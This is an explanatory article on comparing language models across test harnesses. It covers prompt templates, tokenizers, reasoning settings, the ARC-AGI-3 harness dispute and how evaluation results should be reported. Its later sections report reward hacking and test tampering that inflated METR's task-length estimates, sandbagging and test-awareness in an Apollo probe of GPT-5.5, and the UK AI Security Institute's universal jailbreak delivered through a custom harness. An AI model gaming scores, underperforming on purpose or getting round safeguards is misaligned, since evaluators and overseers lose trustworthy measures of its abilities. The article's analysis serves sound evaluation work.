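# Comparing differently built language models: shared tests, model-specific tests and controls for general capability

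## What changes when two different models take the same test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and independent evaluators run benchmarks on large language models and usually publish one percentage per model. Readers then compare the percentages and conclude that one model is better than another at, for example, science questions or programming.

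A model's percentage score depends partly on the software used to test it. A language model by itself only continues text, so someone has to write software that gives it the question, runs the tools it calls, determines when to stop and extracts the answer from its output. This software is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Models from different developers, and even successive models from one developer, need different things from a harness, so anyone comparing them has to decide whether to give every model exactly the same test or adapt the test to each one.

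### From the task file to the score

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For each one, the task file holds the question, four possible answers and a note of which one is right. This much is the same for every model.

The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, a fixed wording that tells the model what to do. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found a different template in each of four public code libraries that administer GPQA Diamond. One ends with an instruction to think step by step, and another requires a last line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. One library also varies the standing instructions by model, with a generic sentence for older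 GPT models, a long text for two Claude models and none for reasoning models. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread could easily be chance.

Next, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. Developers build their own tokenizers, and the same text can take many more tokens with one than with another. Anthropic warned users that a new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 would affect their token counts. According to its later notes on Claude Sonnet 5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the same input produces about 30% more tokens than it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At that rate, 10,000 tokens hold about as much text as 7,700 did before. An evaluator who sets the same token limit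 for models with different tokenizers therefore allows some of them more text than others.

A uniform test can fail to run because each developer's application programming interface (API) determines what a request may contain. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, no longer accepts a temperature setting, according to the same notes that Willison quotes. OpenAI has an older interface, Chat Completions, which many other companies imitate, and a newer one, Responses. Chat Completions would be the obvious choice for a shared test, but GPT-6 Astra cannot call tools through it, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Using the common interface can also lower a score without producing an error message. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on one benchmark between MiniMax's own interface and the Chat Completions format.

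Content filters can also affect results at this stage. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that Google's interface may reject prompts that OpenAI's accepts, because Google's safety thresholds are stricter. The score alone does not show whether a request was blocked or answered badly. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a refusal by that model arrives as a technically successful response containing a refusal marker, so a harness that does not check for the marker will record a wrong answer.

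Most frontier models reason privately before they write a visible answer. In a sample exchange in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, 128 of 148 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Those tokens count towards the output limit, and a model can use up the whole limit before it produces a visible word, so OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. The evaluator usually controls the amount of reasoning through an "effort" setting, but the settings have no common unit. OpenAI lists values from "none" to "max" and notes that each model supports only some of them. Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a harness that keeps the defaults tests the two at different levels. Setting both to "high" does not fully equalise them, since Anthropic says the newer model tends to think more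 per turn at the same setting. Evaluators also can't switch private reasoning off for every model, because Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error when they try.

GPQA Diamond needs no tools, but suppose the evaluator lets the models run calculations in Python. A model calls a tool by writing a structured request, which the harness carries out before returning the result. Developers have different rules for how a harness may describe a tool. Zhu and colleagues cite a parameter type that OpenAI's interface rejects and a keyword that Google's forbids in a tool description. The harness's author must either write descriptions that satisfy every developer's rules or keep a separate version for each developer. Models without a built-in format for tool calls have to write the request as ordinary text. A stray comma can then change the outcome, because a strict parser records a failed call where a lenient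 one repairs the request and runs it.

To extract a model's final answer on GPQA Diamond, the harness usually searches the response for a pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. If the pattern is too narrow, a model that ends with "so the correct option must be C" may get no credit even if C is correct. Comparing the extracted letter with the answer key is the only stage that is identical for every model. Benchmarks with open-ended answers don't have this identical stage, because a second language model often does the grading, and the choice of grader can noticeably change the score, as Epoch AI points out.

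### The range from model-agnostic to model-specific

A model-agnostic evaluation uses the same tasks, interface and scoring for every model and requires nothing specific to any one model. A test comes close to this if it gives every model the 198 questions as plain text, in the same wording, and marks the letter each model chooses.

An evaluation is model-specific if its tasks, interface or method are adapted to one model, or if it can run on only one kind of model. For example, a researcher might build a detector for a pattern in the activations of one open-weight network as it answers. The detector's output would be meaningless on a different network, and outsiders couldn't run it on a model they reach only through an API, because they can't see that model's activations.

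Many tests are partly shared and partly model-specific. For example, an evaluator might use the same procedure to write a different set of questions for each model, based on the behaviour guidelines its developer has published for it, and then score each model on how well it follows its own guidelines.

Even tests that look uniform tend to include some model-specific settings. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists the settings for eleven models that ran on *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in a single harness, Terminus-2. The Claude models ran at high effort and the GPT models at "xhigh", through the Responses interface. Kimi K2.6 had a temperature of 0.6, while several others had 1. Differences like these are roughly what is needed to get eleven models to run properly in one piece of software, so "the same harness" is a matter of degree.

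### Two senses of "architecture"

People often call all these differences architectural, using the word loosely for anything about how a developer builds, trains or serves a model. Strictly, architecture is the design of the neural network. Most well-known language models are transformers, in which each token can draw directly on the tokens before it. State-space models instead carry forward a fixed-size running summary, diffusion models refine a whole stretch of text over several passes, and looped models send their data through the same layers repeatedly.

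All the differences described above, from task file to score, are architectural only in the loose sense, because a tokenizer, an effort setting or a content filter can change while the network design stays the same. So when a frontier model does badly in a shared harness, its architecture in the strict sense is only one of many possible causes, and usually one that outsiders cannot examine. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. (A company could score zero and still have disclosed something, since a single indicator covers several facts.) Outsiders can learn more about open-weight models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of Google's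 Gemma 4 models, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and states that some are dense networks and others are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token.

### Why neither end of the range is neutral

The same setup can suit one model better than another. One model may have been trained on the test's tool format while the format is new to another, and a token limit may cut off a model that writes long answers but not one that writes short ones. Part of the gap between their scores then comes from how well the setup suits each model.

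Adapting the setup to each model removes some of that, but the scores then also depend on the evaluator's work. If an engineer spends a week tuning the prompts for one model and an afternoon on the other, the scores partly reflect that difference in effort. Epoch AI adds that customising the harness for each model risks hill-climbing, or adjusting the setup until the score on that test goes up, whether or not the model would do better on anything else.

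Zhu and colleagues favor a fixed harness for comparing models. They are wary of using a developer's own product as the common harness, because a competitor's score in it would mostly reflect how well that model works with software designed for another. That concern seems right, but it also applies to neutral harnesses, whose tool format and way of handling memory may be closer to what some models were trained on than others.

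### A score as a sum

There is a simple way to write this difficulty down. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, run every model in every harness several times and split each score into five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + setup effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average across all the setups lies above or below the overall average. The setup effect is how far a setup's average across all the models lies above or below the overall average. The interaction is the difference between the average score for a particular pairing of model and setup and the score predicted by adding the two effects to the overall average. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pairing.

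An invented example with two models and two setups, and no noise, has these scores in per cent:

| | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Setup's average | 65 | 57 | 61 |

Model A's effect is −1 and Model B's is +1. Setup 1 is easier, with an effect of +4, while Setup 2's effect is −4. If these effects simply added to the overall average, Model A would score 61 − 1 + 4 = 64 in Setup 1. It scores 70, so the interaction is +6. *Harness-Bench* (2026) uses an equivalent shortcut, which subtracts the row and column averages from the score and adds back the overall average. The other three interactions are −6 for Model A in Setup 2, −6 for Model B in Setup 1 and +6 for Model B in Setup 2.

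The setup effect raises or lowers both models' scores equally, so it cancels out when they are compared within one setup, but the interaction remains. The model effects put Model B ahead by 2 points in both setups. In Setup 1, the interactions shift the gap by 12 points towards Model A, which wins by 10. In Setup 2, they shift it by 12 points towards Model B, which wins by 14. In general, the ranking of two models flips when the difference between their interactions favours the model with the lower model effect and is larger than the difference between their model effects.

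An evaluator who ran only Setup 1 would see scores of 70 and 60 but could not tell how much of the ten-point gap is due to the models. Separating the model effect from the interaction between model and setup requires at least two setups, and separating that interaction from noise also requires repeated runs. The model effect depends on which setups are in the table, since it is only an average over them.

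*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) concludes that a ranking describes the models only if the interaction between model and harness is small compared with the differences between models. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the interaction was large enough to reverse the ranking. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 57% to 49% in one harness and lost by 30% to 60% in another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as that of harness effects, but its regression has no interaction term, so it can't show whether rankings reverse between harnesses.

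### Measuring noise and comparing rankings

The standard error of a score is the typical amount the score would change if the evaluator drew a new set of questions of the same kind and number. For questions marked simply right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a well-known coding benchmark with 164 questions, when half the answers are correct.

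A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals built this way contain the true value, meaning the model's accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, about 95 times in 100. For a model at 77% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 3 points and the interval runs from about 71% to 83%, which is wider than the whole spread that Epoch AI got by changing prompts and temperatures. NIST, the US standards institute, treats accuracy on the benchmark's own questions as a separate quantity that needs a different calculation.

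When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation due to which questions were chosen cancels out. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. (Miller prints a reduction of a third, but the variances and covariance he starts from give a half.) An evaluator who writes separate questions for each model loses this reduction in variance.

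A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same models, from +1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The usual version, Spearman's, ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If two setups rank five models identically except for two swapped neighbours, the correlation is 0.9, whether the neighbours were half a point or twenty points apart. In the invented table it is −1, but with only two models it had to be +1 or −1.

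## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Some research groups have avoided choosing a single setup by running every model in many setups and publishing all the scores. This is expensive, and most evaluators run each model in only one setup. To choose that setup well, they need to know what they want to claim before they build anything.

Suppose a model fails a long task because the harness deleted its record of the first few steps. The result is useful to a company that plans to use the same harness. A government agency would learn very little from it about whether the model could help someone break into a computer network, because an attacker would probably use a better harness.

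### Claims and the setups they need

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support and recommends a setup for each.

A controlled comparison tests whether one model outperforms another under the same conditions. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one harness for every model or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. The report should state all of these, along with the tools, the token use or cost, and any known limitations. OpenAI gives the example of METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of reusable harnesses for all the estimates it publishes together. When it added tasks and moved to new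 testing software, it reported the change and retested models in the new setup.

A claim about capability under strong elicitation is that a system can do a certain kind of task when the evaluator has tried hard to bring out its best performance. To test this, OpenAI recommends the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. The evaluator should report them, along with the time and money spent, and explain why the setup is a credible test of the capability. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what the system can do. A low success rate can also matter if attempts are cheap, so OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. For example, if each attempt costs $50 and 5% succeed, a success costs $1,000 on average.

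A safeguard claim is that a developer's filters, monitors and other protections hold up against a particular kind of attack. To test one, the evaluator has to imitate the attacker, including any software the attacker would write. In a test of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI cites, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern and kept it there across turns. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have made a claim only about resistance to simple prompts. But an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look more dangerous than it is. The report should therefore describe the safeguards, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed.

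Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for tests of agents, models that work through a task over many steps with tools. It thinks a standardised harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out what frontier models can do requires running them in leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, switching the harness changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

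Some claims fall between these categories. A buyer may want to know which of two models is better when each runs in the software that suits it best. The conditions then differ, and the result depends on the software as well as the models. OpenAI wants evaluators to label this a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison. OpenAI also acknowledges that the playbook does not settle how to test what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. A harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how the model misbehaves.

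OpenAI has a commercial interest in some of this advice. It suggests Codex CLI, its own open-source harness, as a shared harness for coding comparisons. Zhu and colleagues object to using one developer's product as the common harness, and their objection applies here. OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capability to run them through Codex at a minimum. That request is easier to defend, because many users of those models will work through Codex.

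### How the ARC-AGI-3 harness handles memory

In 2026, OpenAI and the nonprofit ARC Prize disagreed about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3 because they disagreed about which of these claims a score should support.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses from a few permitted actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with a human baseline, the median among the human testers who completed that level. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*), so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model solved half the games.

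There are 25 public demonstration games and a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize uses to officially rank frontier models. ARC Prize sends the semi-private games to developers' APIs under agreements that the developers will not keep the data.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it gave every model the same system prompt and excluded custom harnesses, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the engineers who had built software around it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which supports excluding such harnesses.

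On each turn, the official harness, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, sends the model the current grid and a history of the game. The model reasons privately and replies with an action and any notes. According to ARC Prize, the harness accepts the action either as a name in ordinary text or in a structured format. It then carries out the action, discards the private reasoning, and keeps a record of the move and notes for the model to read on the next turn.

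The history also had a size limit. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages (rolling truncation). At one character per cell, a grid takes up 4,096 characters, so about 42 grids would fill the allowance. Games can last much longer than that, and one note that ARC Prize later quoted from GPT-6 Astra comes from frame 708 of a game.

A model in this harness therefore has to write good notes as well as learn the game. ARC Prize seems to have recognised this. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in June 2026 it changed the default prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward. Scores from before and after that change are not strictly comparable, even though they come from the shared harness.

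### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones in the official harness. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had finished long commercial video games. Its staff read some of the attempts and saw that the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they did next. They ran the public games again through the Responses interface with two changes:

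- **Retained reasoning.** The model's private reasoning stays in the conversation from one action to the next.
- **Compaction.** When the conversation becomes too long, the model gets a summary of it, where rolling truncation would have deleted the oldest part.

The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one sixth as many output tokens. It thought for less time before each action, OpenAI says, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. It also followed more coherent strategies. (For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

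OpenAI tested its own model on public games and gives one score for both changes together, so their separate contributions are unknown. The size limit also differed slightly, because OpenAI set it at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says the two limits are nearly equal because most of the text consists of grids in which each character is one token.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test a model as its developer trained and deployed it. GPT-5.6 Sol learned to work with access to its earlier reasoning, and it has that access in ChatGPT and Codex. Testing the model without it creates a condition that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI had made a related point in May, when it reported that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated cyberattacks if the harness used compaction.

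The settings OpenAI recommends are features of Responses, an interface it sells. OpenAI advises customers and evaluators to use Responses, and any evaluator who does will publish higher scores for OpenAI's models. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, which ARC Prize's own tests of a later model partly provided.

The effect of these settings probably varies widely between tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of at most 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using the Responses interface. This is possibly because code stays in files that the model can reread, while a theory about a puzzle game exists only in the model's reasoning or notes.

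François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he did not object to general settings that every API customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if different developers' models ran with different settings, but found this acceptable as long as the evaluator clearly reported the settings and the cost.

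That headline also shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier came from different games and settings, so the higher score doesn't show that OpenAI's model was better. Opus 5 played the semi-private games in the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games with OpenAI's settings. It isn't clear which set of games was harder. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on it. To find out which model does better, someone would have to run both on the same games, each with its own developer's settings.

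The official comparison between the two models, 30.2% against 7.8%, may also have been uneven. According to The Decoder, it is unresolved whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness again let the model carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. The new Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

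| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

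The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each harness and come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the adapter's advantage ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 points at low effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, including public games, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

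Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because that setting should leave little private reasoning to retain. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the game's history, probably matters a great deal as well.

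Astra's results in the Standard column are also odd, because it did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps it reasoned more in visible text when it could not reason privately, and the harness kept that text. ARC Prize would have to examine the transcripts to check this. Small differences within either column mean little, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

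### Whether to test the minimal interface or the deployed system

ARC Prize kept both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface that isn't specific to any developer. ARC Prize says this interface gives a player all the information needed to solve each game, and that deciding what to write down is part of the model's job. It believes a future AGI, an artificial general intelligence able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should succeed under these conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

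The argument about AGI is reasonable, because a system that can learn anything a person can should be able to learn to keep a notebook. Astra did this unusually well, inventing a shorthand in which "retract10 to2" stood for part of a planned sequence of moves. But a model can fail the Standard test because it keeps poor notes, even if it would understand the games with its memory intact. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was therefore weak evidence that the model could not learn unfamiliar games, although the score was a fair result for what the Standard harness tests.

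ARC Prize's original objection to custom harnesses applies much less to the Provider Adapter. The engineers who built the failed harness for Opus 4.6 put their own strategies into it, and those strategies did not transfer to another game. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no strategies for any game, and they existed before OpenAI tried them on this benchmark.

Schema, by contrast, is a harness that Zeng and colleagues designed for these games. In it, the model writes each game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's general settings and 95.35% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues reported the last figure themselves, and they obtained it by rerunning at a higher effort the games that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

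It is hard to say how much of a score obtained with a custom harness is due to the model. ARC Prize built a harness with as much human intelligence in it as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public games. ARC Prize keeps custom harnesses on this separate leaderboard and does not normally verify their scores. It also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code, and treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human testers had no such tools.

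### Scores from different harnesses side by side

After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this error and admits that the site's own launch coverage had made it.

In the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, a gap of 55 points, which is still a very large improvement. The mistaken comparison gave a gap of 92 points because it included the 37 points that Astra gained from the change of harness and from running at a different effort level.

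ARC Prize has a Standard score for both models and an adapter score for Astra, but it hasn't published an adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games. This leaves one cell empty in a table of models and setups like the earlier ones. OpenAI's July experiment suggests that Sol would have scored considerably higher than 7.8%, but it used the public games, so its result can't fill that cell. Without the missing score, nobody can say whether the adapter widens or narrows the gap between the two models.

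### The leaderboard since September

ARC Prize said in September that it would report both kinds of result and label each clearly, and this was still in its testing policy in late November 2026. The policy describes the adapter in general terms, as a harness that uses "provider-designed context-management features", so other developers' models can qualify. TNW points out that the adapter relies on documented API features that any developer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it "inaccessible to rival developers". A rival's model would presumably need equivalent features in its own developer's interface.

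Several other models now have scores close to Astra's. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table with entries up to 20 November, lists these among others:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 | OpenAI | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 72.44% |
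| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 10.05% |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 7.78% |

The table has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and no harness labels. The GPT-6 entry is evidently the adapter result, while the entries for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 are Standard results from July. The high scores for Google's and Anthropic's newer models may well come from the adapter, but those models could also have reached them in the Standard harness.

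Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 72.44% isn't labelled as Standard or adapter, so we can't tell whether it did better than GPT-6 Astra. It won by about 10 points if this is a Standard score, but lost by about 27 if it is an adapter score.

The published cost limit doesn't match practice either. ARC Prize says that no semi-private run may cost more than $10,000, and according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* in September, the leaderboard showed only systems below that amount. Yet each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. A reader who relied on the written policy would think that Astra had a much smaller budget than it did.

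### What a report must disclose

OpenAI proposes six items that evaluation reports should cover where security and confidentiality allow. Astra's 99.9% can illustrate how to fill them in.

- **The claim.** The evaluator says whether the test compares systems, estimates the limit of a capability or tests safeguards. Astra's score is about how well the model performs with its developer's own memory features.
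- **The tasks.** Readers need enough detail to understand which skills the tasks require. ARC Prize can't print the semi-private games, but it publishes the public ones and explains what they are for.
- **The tested system.** This covers the model, effort setting, tools, harness and safeguards. Here it is GPT-6 Astra at high effort in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's default is to give models no extra tools such as code execution.
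- **The budget.** ARC Prize gives a cost of $18,817 and makes one run per configuration. OpenAI also asks for the turns, tokens, retries and time allowed.
- **The elicitation methods.** The adapter preserved private reasoning and used compaction.
- **The validity checks.** The evaluator explains how they looked for anything that could make the score misleading. ARC Prize has data agreements with developers and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs that the private games have leaked.

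The last item covers several problems. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers excluded successes due to reward hacking. A model may also refuse tasks it could do, or reproduce answers from its training data. Some tasks are broken, for example because a necessary file is missing.

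Finally, a model that notices it is being tested may do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The evaluation group Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the good result harder to interpret.

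Checks for reward hacking have to cover every model in a comparison. If reviewers remove reward hacking from only one model's score, they create a difference unrelated to ability.

The table below puts OpenAI's three claims together with the system-to-system comparison that the Provider Adapter makes possible.

| Claim | Setup | What to report | What not to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A outperforms model B under the same conditions | Same tasks, scoring and budget; one shared harness, or a small set chosen in advance | Harness and how it handles memory, effort settings, tools, budget, cost, known limitations | That the lower-scoring model lacks the ability, or that A would also win in another harness |
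| Model A with its developer's features outperforms model B with its developer's features | Same tasks and scoring; general features open to all API customers, with nothing built for the benchmark | Every setting that differs, the cost of each run, and the label "system-to-system" | That the models alone account for the gap |
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget | Elicitation work, time and cost, why the setup is credible, whether the score was still rising | That a failure proves inability, or that the system outranks one that had less tuning |
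| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack for a defined attacker and budget | Safeguard settings, attack strategy, harness, effort allowed | That the safeguards would stop an attacker with more skill or money |

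## Writing tasks that any language model can take

A controlled comparison is only possible if every model can attempt every task. All language models read and write text, so an evaluator can keep to tasks that need nothing else. A question about a graph, for example, can list the plotted values in the prompt, and then a model that can't read images can answer it too. (The question also gets easier for the other models, which no longer have to read the values off the curve.)

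### Instructions that assume no special feature

Good instructions specify the form of the answer and leave the method to the model. Any model that follows instructions can end its response with "Answer:" and a temperature in degrees Celsius. But "use your scratchpad first" suits only models that have a scratchpad, and "think step by step" may make a model that has already reasoned privately reason again in visible text.

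Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They count wording that defines the task, such as the persona in a customer-service test, as part of the benchmark, and any procedure for solving the task as part of the harness. One tool-calling benchmark has a prompt of about 200 words that only specifies the output format. The prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose harness, has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a planning routine. An evaluator who reports scores obtained with either prompt as "tool use" credits the model with the quality of the longer prompt.

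The position of the instructions can matter too. Gringras (2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding*) tested six models on safety benchmarks in several harnesses, with each benchmark's instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation. In a trial of another harness, a restrictive benchmark prompt in the system prompt suppressed the harness's own functions in all ten cases tried with GPT-5.2. Putting the instructions in the user's message would probably have avoided the conflict.

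Base models, which have learned only to continue text, may not follow instructions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing such models, therefore conveys the task by example. Each prompt starts with five solved questions, chosen by hand so that the correct answers are balanced across the letters. *OLMES* also puts a space before each option's letter, because most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Without the space, the model would be given one token in the list of options and have to produce another in its answer.

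### Scoring the outcome, and what to do about cheating

Models solve the same problem in different ways. One may edit a file directly, while another writes a script to do it. A scoring rule that gives points for particular steps favours models that happen to work as the rule's author expected. It is usually fairer to score only the result, for example by running a set of tests on the finished program. The exception is a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, which is designed to measure how efficiently the model completes the task.

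Scoring only the result can reward cheating, since a program may pass because the model fixed the bug or because it tampered with the tests. This would matter less for comparisons if every model cheated equally often, but there is no reason to expect that. METR's correction for reward hacking, which OpenAI cites, cut GPT-5.4's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. A model that never cheats and has an estimate of 9 hours would rank below GPT-5.4 before the correction and above it afterwards, even though both were originally scored by the same rule.

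An evaluator who finds cheating can count the attempt as a success or a failure, or leave it out. For example, two hypothetical models each attempt 100 tasks and solve 50 honestly. Model C fails the other 50, while Model D cheats on 20 and fails 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | 50% | 70% |
| Counts as failure | 50% | 50% |
| Left out | 50% | 62.5% |

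Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since Model D might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the 20 tasks were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat when they are stuck. Finding out what Model D can do on them requires closing the shortcuts and running the tasks again.

METR's long-task estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher value.

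### Extracting the answer

Small differences in how software reads the answers can change a score even when the model and questions are the same. In late 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre each ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on the same model with the same style of prompt and got different results. According to the blog post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, together they traced the discrepancy to output parsing and token limits.

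An extractor should therefore accept "C", "(C)", "option C" and the full text of option C. It also needs a rule for responses that mention several options, because a model may write "A is tempting" before answering C. Gringras takes the last answer given. Even with good rules, someone should check a sample of each model's responses against their scores. Gringras did this and found that a bug in an extraction pattern had created a false 48-point gap on a test of factual recall. It also helps to report what share of each model's responses the extractor could not read. If the share is 1% for one model and 8% for another, up to 8 points of the gap between them could come from formatting.

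Rule-based grading can work very well when software can tell whether two answers are equivalent. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates per benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the grading software simplified expressions and checked whether they were mathematically equal. The average correlation between the models' rankings under different templates was 0.96, the same as when a language model did the grading.

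### Graders and their own developers' models

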